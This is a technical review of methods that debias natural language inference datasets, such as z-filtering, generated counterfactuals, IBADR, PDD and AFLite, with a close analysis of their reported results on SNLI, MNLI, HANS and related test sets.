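One way to keep the correct examples is to offset them with edited copies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the pairs of adjacent words most strongly associated with a label and samples examples that contain them. A language model then makes small changes to the subject, action or setting of each premise so that the label changes. Entailments become contradictions, contradictions become entailments, and neutral examples are split evenly between the two. Other language models check the results.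 This is meant to make each word pair appear about equally often with two conflicting labels. It would only partly remove the bias that the z-statistic measures, because with three labels an uninformative word pair would appear with each label a third of the time. If a word pair occurs 1,000 times, split evenly between two labels, its z is 11.2 for both, and a model can still learn that the third label is unlikely.

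### FinNLI: filtering pairs that a language model wrote

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) used z-filtering to build *FinNLI*, an inference dataset for finance. They took premises from annual reports, regulatory filings and earnings calls, and prompted GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. The training and development sets, 18,000 pairs in total, come from Llama's filtered output. The feature list resembles the one for SNLI but adds the number and density of financial terms in the hypothesis. Neither a hypothesis-only model nor a null feature appears in the list.

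They set *k* to 20 and the batch size to 200, and found that a larger *k* or smaller batches removed more pairs and lowered the z-values further. A larger *k* blocks more features at once, and smaller batches mean more frequent updates, so a feature has less time to build up a correlation before the filter blocks it.

| Before filtering | z | After filtering | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" (neutral) | 94.7 | overlap above 0.5 (entailment) | 35.2 |
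| "may be" (neutral) | 63.7 | overlap above 0.4 (entailment) | 34.3 |
| "influence" (neutral) | 60.6 | overlap above 0.6 (entailment) | 31.6 |
| "influenced" (neutral) | 60.1 | "no" (contradiction) | 30.6 |

Like SNLI's workers, Llama tended to repeat certain wording. For neutral hypotheses, which might be true, it often wrote that something "may" happen or that various "factors" could "influence" it. The ten strongest features before filtering all indicate the neutral label. Two of them, "flu" and "actors", are probably fragments of "influence" and "factors", so the list probably contains fewer than ten separate clues.

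Filtering cut the highest z in FinNLI by nearly two thirds, to 35.2, which is still twice the highest value in Wu and colleagues' final SNLI set. Since z grows with the amount of data and FinNLI is probably much smaller, its remaining skew is likely to be much stronger than that of the SNLI set. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that models can still exploit the remaining skew.

Before filtering, the word "might" had a z of 56.8 for neutral. Magomere and colleagues report that filtering reduced this to 25.8, but their table lists the second value under contradiction. This could be a misprint, but the algorithm can also produce such a switch. While "might" is on the neutral list, the filter continues to admit contradictions that contain it. If the word is rare in entailments, it can end up overrepresented in both neutral and contradiction examples.

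Magomere and colleagues also tested a model trained on SNLI and MNLI. The shortcuts it learned there should help it less on filtered pairs, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 79% on earnings calls, from 84% to 79% on regulatory filings and from 85% to 82% on annual reports. On the filings, macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, fell further, from 84% to 75%. This gap suggests that the filter removed more examples of some labels, probably neutral, than of others, which is the imbalance that the null feature is meant to prevent. The final training set is balanced because they drew equally from each label after filtering.

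They conclude that the deleted pairs were mostly ones the model had got right, probably by exploiting biases. That is plausible, but wrong labels could also explain part of the drop. Finance experts who checked a sample of the generated pairs changed 14% of the labels that matched an NLI model's prediction and 47% of those that didn't. Many of the model's apparent errors were therefore errors in the generated labels, so a filter that mostly removes pairs the model gets right increases the share of wrong labels in the remaining data.

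## Results of z-filtering on SNLI and MNLI, alone and with generated examples

Wu and colleagues tested z-filtering by only deleting examples and by also adding new ones generated by a language model. Deletion alone lowered accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set and did not measurably improve it on SNLI-hard. With generated examples added, accuracy rose on SNLI-hard, MNLI-hard and HANS, and one version of the data achieved this without lowering accuracy on the ordinary test sets.

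### Deletion alone

Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on all 549,000 SNLI pairs and, separately, on the 127,000 that z-filtering keeps, with five runs each. Filtering reduced accuracy on SNLI from 90.45% to 84.93%. On SNLI-hard, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, accuracy was 80.34% before filtering and 80.52% after. The standard deviations between runs were 0.46 and 1.03 points, so the 0.18-point difference could easily be chance.

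The filter changed what the model learned. SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the test set, so these scores imply that accuracy on the remaining, easier pairs fell from about 95% to about 87%. The whole loss is on pairs whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, which is consistent with the model relying less on such clues. Accuracy did not improve on the hard pairs, where relying less on these misleading clues should have helped, probably because the model had less than a quarter of the data to learn the task from.

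The ablation doesn't include a random sample of 127,000 unfiltered pairs, so it can't separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data. For a rough comparison, Wang and colleagues trained BERT-base on a random 100,000 of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, and its accuracy on the matched development set was 81.03%, against 83.87% with all the data. If the effect is similar on SNLI, the smaller size explains about half of the 5.5-point loss. On the hard pairs, the benefit of filtering may then have roughly offset the harm from having less data. But SNLI's photo captions are more uniform than MNLI's ten genres, so a model may need less data to learn SNLI, in which case more of the loss is due to the filter.

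### A generator for replacement pairs

If the filtered set is too small, new pairs without the biased features can fill it up again. To write them, Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 large, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They turned each training example into a sequence of premise, label and hypothesis and trained the model to predict the sequence word by word. The model therefore learns the product

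p(premise) × p(label | premise) × p(hypothesis | label, premise)

The generator produces a premise first, then a label, then a hypothesis that fits both. Two other orders worked less well in preliminary tests.

The hypotheses often didn't fit their labels, so Wu and colleagues added unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted text. They gave each training pair a wrong label and penalised the model for still predicting the same hypothesis. Each word adds −log(1 − *p*) to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word under the wrong label. For example, if an entailment pair is labelled a contradiction and the model still gives "outdoors" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, while at 0.1 it is only 0.1. The penalty has half the weight of the ordinary loss.

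Wu and colleagues also checked every generated pair with a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on the original dataset, and kept a pair only if the classifier gave its label a probability above 0.95. The discarded pairs generally had ungrammatical text or wrong labels, but some odd pairs passed. In one, the premise describes a hair stylist performing a haircut, and the contradiction is "A hailer is performing surgery".

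Because z-filtering rejected about 85% of this generator's pairs, Wu and colleagues trained it further on the results of z-filtering the original dataset. They trained on the kept pairs as usual. In the rejected pairs, they applied the unlikelihood penalty only to the words that formed a biased feature, and trained on the other words as usual. For example, if the filter rejects the contradiction "A man is sleeping" because of "sleeping", the generator still learns to write "A man is", but becomes less likely to continue with "sleeping". Penalising every word in a rejected pair would have discouraged good words too and led to ungrammatical text. When a biased feature belongs to the whole hypothesis, such as its length or the hypothesis-only model's prediction, the penalty covers all the hypothesis's words.

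Wu and colleagues generated 5 million pairs with this debiased generator for SNLI and 4 million with a second one for MNLI. Judging by the sizes of their combined datasets, about 2.0 million of the SNLI pairs passed the confidence filter. Z-filtering then kept 808,000 of them, or 40%, compared with 15% for the plain generator. For each dataset, training the generator took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and generating the pairs took another 35 hours.

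The confidence filter has a larger effect than any other part of the procedure. When Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on 549,000 generated pairs without this filter, accuracy was 75.43% on SNLI and 76.05% on SNLI-hard. With the same number of confidence-filtered pairs, it was 88.59% and 80.41%. The model trained without the filter scored slightly higher on SNLI-hard than on the full test set, so it seems to have relied very little on clues in the hypothesis. But it was much worse at the task, so a small gap between the two scores doesn't show that a model performs well.

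### Three debiased datasets

Wu and colleagues combined the original and generated pairs in three ways:

- **Z-Aug** (Z-augmentation) keeps the whole original dataset and uses it as the seed for conditional z-filtering of the generated pairs. This gives 1,142,475 pairs for SNLI and 744,326 for MNLI.
- **Par-Z** (parallel z-filtering) filters the original and generated pairs separately and merges the results, for 933,085 and 740,811 pairs.
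- **Seq-Z** (sequential z-filtering) filters the original dataset and uses what remains as the seed for filtering the generated pairs, for 927,906 and 744,200 pairs.

Z-Aug keeps the biased examples and only dilutes them. Almost half of its SNLI pairs are human-written, compared with about one in seven in Par-Z and Seq-Z.

The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in per cent. The models in the SNLI and SNLI-hard rows were trained on versions of SNLI, and those in the other rows on versions of MNLI. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

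| Test set | Original data | Z-Aug | Par-Z | Seq-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.45 | 90.67 | 88.11 | 88.08 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.34 ± 0.46 | 81.78 ± 0.53 | 82.81 ± 0.37 | 82.82 ± 0.15 |
| MNLI matched | 84.11 | 85.12 | 83.27 | 83.41 |
| MNLI mismatched | 83.51 | 84.09 | 82.95 | 83.17 |
| MNLI-hard matched | 75.88 | 78.60 | 79.19 | 79.19 |
| MNLI-hard mismatched | 75.75 | 78.51 | 78.49 | 78.44 |
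| HANS | 54.36 ± 2.56 | 62.57 ± 5.91 | 65.11 ± 5.62 | 67.69 ± 3.53 |
| Adversarial suite, average | 71.2 ± 0.8 | 74.3 ± 1.3 | 75.2 ± 1.4 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |

On SNLI, Seq-Z gains 2.5 points on the hard pairs but loses 2.4 on the full test set, which implies that accuracy on the easier pairs falls from about 95% to about 91%. Z-Aug gains only 1.4 points on the hard pairs but loses nothing on the full test set. On MNLI, Z-Aug looks like the best choice, because it gains about as much as the other two versions on the hard sets and also improves slightly on the ordinary ones.

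Each MNLI and MNLI-hard score in the table comes from the single run that did best on the development data, because the MNLI leaderboard limits submissions. Averages over five runs on the matched hard development set rise by about the same amount, from 76.39% to about 78.9% for all three versions, so picking the best run doesn't explain the gains. But Wu and colleagues also used the hard development sets while developing their method, so MNLI-hard was not an entirely fresh test.

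Scores on HANS improve the most and vary the most between runs. The standard deviation for Z-Aug is almost six points, so a typical run could score anywhere from 57% to 68%. All three versions clearly beat the original data, but five runs are too few to rank them. Wu and colleagues give only overall scores, so part of the 13-point gain from Seq-Z may come from the model predicting "non-entailment" more often.

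Seq-Z raises the average on the adversarial suite by 4.2 points, and HANS alone accounts for 1.9 of them. Scores rise by 6.3 points on pairs whose individual words point to the wrong label, 4.1 on pairs that target surface patterns in the hypothesis, and 3.6 on pairs that depend on word meaning. They rise by only 0.7 points on pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped, and by 0.1 on the stress tests. Neither z-filtering nor the generator trains the model to handle the irrelevant text and spelling errors in the stress tests.

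### Separating filtering, generation and quantity

Seq-Z changes the examples, their source and their number at once. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on several other combinations of the SNLI data. In the table, "plain" means the generator before its debiasing training and "debiased" means the generator after it. All generated pairs passed the confidence filter.

| Training data | Pairs | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
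|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| Z-filtered SNLI | 127,000 | 84.93 | 80.52 |
| Debiased generator only | 549,000 | 88.59 | 80.41 |
| Debiased generator only, z-filtered | 549,000 | 88.12 | 80.67 |
| Seq-Z, reduced to SNLI's size | 549,000 | 87.59 | 82.35 |
| Seq-Z with the plain generator | 549,000 | 88.15 | 82.20 |
| SNLI plus plain generator, no z-filter | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 80.85 |
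| SNLI plus debiased generator, no z-filter | 1,142,000 | 90.72 | 81.45 |
| Z-Aug | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 81.78 |

The number of training pairs has little effect on the SNLI-hard score. When Wu and colleagues cut Seq-Z from 928,000 pairs to 549,000, the score fell by only half a point and was still two points higher than with the same amount of original data. Adding about 3.2 million pairs from the plain generator to SNLI, without z-filtering, raised the score by just half a point, to 80.82%.

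The best evidence for filtering comes from comparing two training sets that use the plain generator. A model trained on SNLI plus the generator's unfiltered output scores 80.85% on SNLI-hard. Z-filtering both the human and the generated pairs raises the score to 82.20% with less than half as much data. This gain of 1.35 points is at least five times either standard deviation (0.27 and 0.23 points). However, the score on the ordinary test set falls by 2.5 points.

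These rows also rule out the explanation that the generated pairs help simply by transferring knowledge from the stronger model used in the confidence filter. That model, RoBERTa-large, scores 83.61% on SNLI-hard, but the plain generator's pairs went through the same filter and added only half a point.

Z-filtered human pairs are no better than the full dataset on SNLI-hard, and neither are z-filtered generated pairs at the same size. Combining the two improves accuracy by about two points. A plausible explanation is that the human pairs have more reliable labels and more varied wording but are too few, while the generated pairs add enough examples. Leaving the human pairs unfiltered loses part of this gain, since Z-Aug scores a point lower than Seq-Z despite having more data.

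Within Seq-Z, the generator's debiasing training makes no clear difference to accuracy (82.35% against 82.20%). Its main benefit there is that the filter keeps more of the generated pairs. Debiasing the generator seems to matter more when the original data is kept. In the three rows with 1,142,000 pairs, switching to the debiased generator adds 0.6 points on SNLI-hard, and z-filtering its output adds another 0.3. The standard deviations are about half a point, so the 0.3 could be chance.

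The ablation covers only SNLI and SNLI-hard, so it can't explain the much larger gains on HANS, where overlap between the premise and hypothesis matters more than clues in the hypothesis alone. Wu and colleagues also combined their data with product of experts, which brought the SNLI-hard score to 84.48%.

### IBADR: a weak model in place of a feature list

Wang and colleagues replaced z-filtering's list of features with the confidence of a weak model, a copy of GPT-2 large trained on just 2,000 random pairs. With so few examples, a model mostly picks up surface clues. If it is confident of the correct label, the pair probably contains such clues. Their method is called IBADR, for Iterative Bias-Aware Dataset Refinement, and it starts with a pool that contains the original training pairs:

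1. Sort the pool by the probability that the weak model gives to each pair's correct label, and divide it into five groups of equal size. Each group has a number, its bias indicator, from 1 (least biased) to 5 (most biased).
2. Train a generator, again GPT-2 large, to write a pair for a given label and bias indicator.
3. Generate 200,000 pairs with a low bias indicator.
4. Discard the pairs whose label a classifier finds doubtful, as Wu and colleagues did, and add the rest to the pool.

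Five rounds expand MNLI from 393,000 pairs to about 1.0 million and SNLI from 549,000 to about 1.1 million. All the original pairs stay in the training data, as in Z-Aug.

Always requesting the least biased pairs made the output repetitive. The weak model kept giving low scores to certain patterns, such as a premise that negates the hypothesis with "not", and the generator then produced more of them. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues gave the generator bias indicator 1 or 2 at random, and in each round trained the weak model further on 2,000 pairs from the growing pool so that it would recognise patterns that had become common. Without these changes, accuracy on HANS falls from 71.68% to 67.79%.

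Removing the bias indicators altogether has a larger effect, leaving HANS accuracy at 63.07%, less than two points above the 61.22% that BERT-base reaches when trained on the original MNLI. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding on SNLI that generated pairs add little without some control on their biases. With that control, adding 10,000 pairs raises HANS accuracy from 61.22% to 67.11%, more than half of the gain from adding 600,000. Adding 900,000 brings no further improvement.

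A weak model's prediction for a pair can also be uncertain because the pair's label is wrong or debatable. The least biased group probably contains disproportionately many such pairs, and the generator learns from them. The confidence filter should remove most of the resulting errors, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong labels may remain.

IBADR avoids Seq-Z's loss on ordinary test data. BERT-base scores 85.17% on the matched MNLI development set after training on IBADR's data, compared with 82.55% for Seq-Z and 83.87% for the original data. On the SNLI development set it scores 90.32%, close to the 90.61% it gets from the original data. On the Scramble Test, a challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts, it scores 92.31%, compared with 87.87% for Seq-Z and 72.74% for the original SNLI data.

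On the adversarial suite, IBADR averages 76.4%, one point above Seq-Z. It does better on five of the seven parts, but slightly worse on surface patterns in the hypothesis (76.3% against 77.8%) and on pairs with misleading individual words (68.8% against 71.1%). A list of suspicious words is most useful for these two kinds of bias, so dropping the list may have lowered both scores.

### PDD: rewriting the biased pairs

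Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had to train a generator on each dataset. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, avoided this training by rewriting existing pairs with a masked language model, which is pretrained to fill in blanks in a text. Their method, PDD, applies the z-statistic to single words, to overlap above 0.8 and to the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. It starts with the hypothesis-only predictions, which have the highest z, and then moves on to overlap and single words. Unlike z-filtering, it also corrects features that occur too rarely with a label.

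If a feature occurs too often with a label, PDD blanks out the feature and some other words, fills the blanks and replaces the old pair with the new one. Guo and colleagues give the example of the contradiction "He is sleeping" and "Nobody sleeps", which becomes "He is awake" and "He sleeps", still a contradiction but without "nobody". If a feature occurs too rarely with a label, PDD keeps the feature, blanks out and refills other words, then adds the new pair and keeps the original. From the entailment "Everyone stays" and "Nobody leaves", it can make "Nobody stays" and "Nobody remains", which is also an entailment and contains "nobody". PDD stops once every z is within a set threshold.

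Human editors of the kind Gardner and colleagues analysed keep a word and change the label, whereas PDD keeps the label, so the new text has to fit it. To encourage this, Guo and colleagues place "Yes" (entailment), "Maybe" (neutral) or "No" (contradiction) between the two sentences while the model fills the blanks. They then generate several candidates and keep the one for which a BERT classifier assigns the label the highest probability.

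On MNLI, BERT-base scores 85.09% on the matched test set and 78.67% on its hard subset, almost the same as with Z-Aug (85.12% and 78.60%). On HANS, Guo and colleagues report a rise from 63.25% to 68.96%. They compare this with 67.69% for Z-Aug, but Wu and colleagues report 67.69% for Seq-Z and 62.57% for Z-Aug.

Ordinary data augmentation helped much less than PDD. Translating sentences into another language and back raised accuracy to 77.1% on the matched hard development set and 64.7% on HANS, compared with 79.12% and 68.96% for PDD. Random edits to the text lowered both scores slightly below those for the original data. Guo and colleagues also reduced the z threshold to zero, which expanded the dataset to 740,000 pairs, and both scores fell by about half a point or less. As on SNLI, the content of the added pairs matters more than their number.

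They also left out one part of the method at a time:

| Version of PDD | MNLI-hard matched, development set | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI, no PDD | 76.42 | 63.25 |
| Full method | 79.12 | 68.96 |
| Without single words | 78.56 | 67.58 |
| Without lexical overlap | 78.80 | 66.49 |
| Without hypothesis-only predictions | 76.70 | 64.52 |
| Without the confidence filter | 74.87 | 56.96 |

Without the hypothesis-only predictions, almost all of the gain on MNLI-hard disappears. So does most of the gain on HANS, which is more surprising because HANS tests shortcuts that depend on both sentences. Guo and colleagues conclude that the features are not independent. Another possible reason is that the hypothesis-only feature has by far the highest z and so probably triggers most of the rewriting, including changes that happen to weaken the overlap shortcut. Without the confidence filter, the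 results are worse than with the original data, so rewriting does harm when too many labels no longer fit the rewritten examples.

Guo and colleagues also tested their model, without further training, on seven datasets from other sources. Unlike the pairs in a challenge set, these pairs were not selected to defeat a particular shortcut. Accuracy rose on six of the seven datasets, and the change averaged 1.24 points across all seven. The largest gain was 4.0 points, on RTE, and the only loss was 1.1 points, on SICK. Some of the test sets are tiny. The WNLI development set has 71 pairs, so its gain of 1.4 points amounts to a single pair.

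### Comparing the methods on HANS

The published HANS scores can't rank the methods, because each group started from a different baseline. All three trained BERT-base on the original MNLI, yet their scores differ by up to nine points:

| Method | HANS, original MNLI | HANS, refined MNLI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Aug | 54.36 | 62.57 | 8.2 |
| Seq-Z | 54.36 | 67.69 | 13.3 |
| IBADR | 61.22 | 71.67 | 10.5 |
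| PDD | 63.25 | 68.96 | 5.7 |

IBADR has the highest final score, followed by PDD. Seq-Z has the largest gain and PDD the smallest, but a model that starts at 54% has more room to improve. Each baseline is an average over several runs, so the large differences between them are probably due partly to details of training, not just chance. For instance, Wang and colleagues trained for up to eight passes over the data, and Wu and colleagues for up to five.

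Wang and colleagues also provide a fairer comparison, because they retrained larger models on both datasets themselves. BERT-large scored 65.28% on HANS with the original MNLI, 70.35% with Wu and colleagues' data and 77.22% with IBADR's. On the matched MNLI development set, the scores were 86.65%, 85.29% and 86.83%. Another group has thus confirmed that z-filtered data raises scores on HANS and lowers them on ordinary MNLI, although the gain on HANS was only five points here. IBADR did better on both tests, but its inventors ran the comparison.

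### Work from 2025

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) describes synthetic training data from large language models as an increasingly common way to make classifiers more robust. FinNLI is one example, and it also uses z-filtering. After training on MNLI, the pretrained model BART-large reached a macro F1 of 72.1% on FinNLI's test set. Magomere and colleagues raised this to 74.2% by training it further on the filtered financial pairs. Those pairs also taught the model about financial text, so the gain can't be attributed to the filter.

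*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* shows more clearly what happens when a model sees only debiased data. ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, scores 89.4% on SNLI after ordinary training. Further training on 29,262 pairs, half from SNLI and half copies whose premises GPT-5 mini has edited to change the label, lowers its SNLI accuracy to 84.1%. If each pass over the data also includes an equal number of random SNLI pairs, accuracy is 88.4%. This resembles Wu and colleagues' results, in which Z-Aug kept the original data and maintained accuracy, while Seq-Z filtered the original data and lost 2.4 points.

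The benefit appears on a contrast set of 468 SNLI pairs and their 468 edited copies. The main measure is consistency, the share of cases where the model labels both the original and its copy correctly. A model that uses only the hypothesis scores zero, because in each copy the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. Consistency rises from 63.5% to 81.0%, with or without the random SNLI pairs in training.

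Some of this gain may come from the contrast set's label imbalance. The editing never produces neutral pairs, so only a sixth of the set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. The training pairs come from the same procedure and share this imbalance. A model can therefore improve on the contrast set just by predicting "neutral" less often, which would also lower its accuracy on SNLI. Adding random SNLI pairs makes the labels more balanced, which could explain part of the recovery to 88.4%. Testing on SNLI-hard or HANS, which do not come from this procedure, would show how much of the gain carries over to other data.

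## Removing the examples a model finds easy

Z-filtering can only remove correlations with the features on its list, whereas AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) doesn't use a list. It removes the examples that simple classifiers most often label correctly, whatever clues they use. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it to build WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank to fill with one of two names or nouns. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then developed a theory for AFLite and applied it to SNLI.

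AFLite removes easy examples on the assumption that they teach shortcuts. But an example can also be easy because it is simple, and a model without any shortcuts would get it right too. AFLite can't distinguish between the two cases, which matters for most of the results below.

### Representation bias

AFLite works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each premise and hypothesis. The quantity it tries to reduce is representation bias, the best accuracy that a given family of classifiers can reach on unseen examples from the embeddings alone. Le Bras and colleagues make this precise with random splits. Take a dataset *S*, hold out a random part *T*, train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on *T*. The representation bias is the average over all possible choices of *T*:

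R(*S*) = average over *T* of the accuracy on *T* of a classifier trained on *S* without *T*

The ideal filter would look at every subset with at least *n* examples and pick the one with the lowest R.

Nobody can compute the exact average, because it needs a new classifier for each way of holding out examples, and there are about 138 billion ways to hold out 20 examples from a set of 40. The ideal filter would also have to repeat the calculation for every candidate subset, and the number of ways to choose 92,000 pairs from SNLI's 550,000 has more than 100,000 digits.

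Sampling solves the first problem. Give each example *i* a predictability score p(*i*), the share of classifiers that label it correctly, counting only classifiers that did not train on it. If the held-out part always has the same size, then

R(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ p(*i*)

where |*S*| is the number of examples. Representation bias is therefore just the average predictability score. A few dozen random splits give a fair estimate of each score, and deleting the examples with the highest scores brings the average down.

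The search over subsets is still hard because deleting an example changes the scores of the others. The classifiers that score them can no longer train on the deleted example. AFLite deletes the highest-scoring examples in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch. It doesn't check whether deleting different examples would have lowered the average score further, so it may miss the best subset.

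### The algorithm on SNLI

1. Train RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training set, then set that tenth aside. Run the remaining pairs through this "warm-up" model and store the embedding from its last layer before the output.
2. Draw 50,000 of the remaining pairs at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings and use it to label all the others. Do this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
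3. Divide each pair's number of correct predictions by its total number of predictions. This is its predictability score.
4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the dataset reaches its target size or fewer than 10,000 pairs pass the threshold.

A pair with 58 correct predictions out of 64 has a score of 0.91. That is above the threshold of 0.75, so AFLite can remove the pair, but it does so in this round only if the score is among the 10,000 highest. Most pairs get fewer than 64 predictions, because a classifier doesn't label the pairs it trained on. At the start, a pair misses about six predictions for this reason. When only 92,000 pairs remain, each classifier trains on more than half of them, so a pair gets about 29 predictions. With so few predictions, chance alone typically moves a score near the threshold by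 0.08.

Reaching 92,000 pairs takes about 40 rounds and 2,600 linear classifiers. This requires less computation than it may seem, since the embeddings never change and RoBERTa trains only once. Repeating the filtering also matters. Le Bras and colleagues tried ranking the pairs once with a single model and deleting the most predictable ones all at once. RoBERTa-large scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, against 62.6% on an AFLite dataset of the same size, so the single pass had left more easy pairs in.

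They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a known bias. The points formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and three quarters of them had extra features that revealed the label. With the circles furthest apart, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance for two labels. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which can learn circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the circles closest together, however, it fell from 83.8% to 70.7%, so filtering made the task harder even for a model that could solve it.

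In this artificial data, a linear classifier could use the biased features but not the real pattern. SNLI embeddings do not separate the two in this way. RoBERTa-large reaches 88.3% on the ordinary SNLI development set after training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs, so a warm-up model trained on about 55,000 has probably learned much of the task as well as its shortcuts. A linear classifier can then get the right answer for many pairs from the model's embeddings, and these pairs get high scores whether or not they contain a shortcut.

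### Out-of-distribution results

To test generalisation, Le Bras and colleagues stopped the filter when 182,000 pairs remained, because some extra training data helps on unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa-large on these pairs, on all of SNLI and on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, with five runs each. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard deviations. The HANS rows cover only the non-entailment pairs.

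| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| NLI Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Stress tests, antonyms and numbers | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 68.4 ± 3.0 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
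| Stress tests, spelling | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

The random subset shows the effect of having less data. Cutting SNLI to a third at random lowers the lexical-overlap score by 32 points, while using AFLite to choose the same number of pairs raises it by 6. On all three HANS heuristics, training on AFLite's pairs gives scores 25 to 38 points higher than training on random ones, so the choice of pairs clearly matters. Compared with training on the full dataset, the most certain gain is on the subsequence heuristic. The gain on the constituent heuristic is almost as large but much less certain, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

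Elsewhere the differences are small. Accuracy rises from 57.8% to 58.7% on the diagnostic pairs about logic and from 65.7% to 66.5% on those about word meaning, and falls from 73.5% to 72.0% on the stress tests that add irrelevant text. On the knowledge pairs, random selection does better than AFLite. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the filtered data matches or beats the full data, to within the standard deviation. One exception is the pairs that depend on who does what to whom (predicate-argument structure), where accuracy falls from 72.6% to 69.9%, which is more than either standard deviation (1.3 and 0.9 points).

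The Adversarial NLI experiment compared models trained first on all of SNLI with models trained first on its AFLite subset. Both were then trained further on each round's own data. Starting from the AFLite subset raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% on the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% on the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% on the third. These are single runs with no random subset for comparison, so only the first gain is large enough to take seriously.

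### Where the HANS gain comes from

Le Bras and colleagues don't report accuracy on the entailment half of HANS, so their results can't show whether the gain comes partly from the model predicting entailment less often.

The pairs AFLite removes have more word overlap than the ones it keeps, and the filtered dataset contains many more neutral pairs than contradictions. AFLite has nothing like z-filtering's null feature to keep the labels balanced. A model trained on the filtered data will probably predict neutral more often, which counts as non-entailment on HANS. The fall in accuracy on predicate-argument structure also suggests that the model did not become better at working out who paid whom, although the smaller training set may explain part of the fall.

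The HANS score of 59.6% that Wu and colleagues list for RoBERTa-large with AFLite probably covers only the non-entailment pairs, because it equals the average of the three non-entailment scores, 94.1, 46.3 and 38.5. The same average is 46.1% for training on the full dataset and 30.0% for the random subset. The 59.6% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 65.3% that Wu and colleagues report for RoBERTa-base trained on ordinary SNLI, which is an overall score. That comparison would make AFLite look harmful.

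The average gain on the non-entailment half is 13.5 points, so overall accuracy improves only if the loss on the entailment half is smaller than that. A loss that large is possible, but the model has not switched to predicting non-entailment everywhere, because it still predicts entailment for more than half of the non-entailment pairs built on the subsequence and constituent heuristics.

### The drop from 92.6% to 62.6%

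The best-known AFLite result is that RoBERTa-large scores 92.6% on SNLI and 62.6% on its filtered version. The test pairs in that version were filtered too, because Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite before dividing the data into training and test sets, as *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also points out. Removing easy test pairs lowers the score even if the model has learned just as much, so the drop can't be attributed to training on filtered data alone.

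Le Bras and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model trained on filtered pairs and tested on ordinary ones, which would show how much filtering reduces in-distribution accuracy. But they report that training on a random 92,000 pairs gives 88.3% on the ordinary development set. Having less data therefore lowers accuracy by about four points, and most of the 30-point drop must come from what is in the filtered data, including the harder test pairs.

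As a way of making a harder benchmark, the filter works on more models than the one that supplied the embeddings:

| Model | Ordinary SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
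| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

ESIM is an older neural network for NLI that uses pretrained word representations from ELMo. Even filtering with ESIM's embeddings removes pairs that RoBERTa finds easy, and filtering with RoBERTa's embeddings produces the hardest set for all three full models. The hypothesis-only score falls by 23.5 points but stays well above one third, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Some of that remaining gap may reflect the surplus of neutral pairs rather than clues in the wording.

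Le Bras and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNLI and on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. RoBERTa's score almost certainly fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI. These final scores follow the paper's text, but its table has the two datasets the other way round. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) reports 90.2% on MNLI and 93.7% on QNLI for the same model, which fits the table's starting scores only if its row labels are swapped. In the row marked "QNLI", the models that saw only part of the input also fall to 43% and 44%. Those scores are plausible for MNLI, which has three labels, but odd for QNLI, which has two, because always guessing the more common label would give at least 50%.

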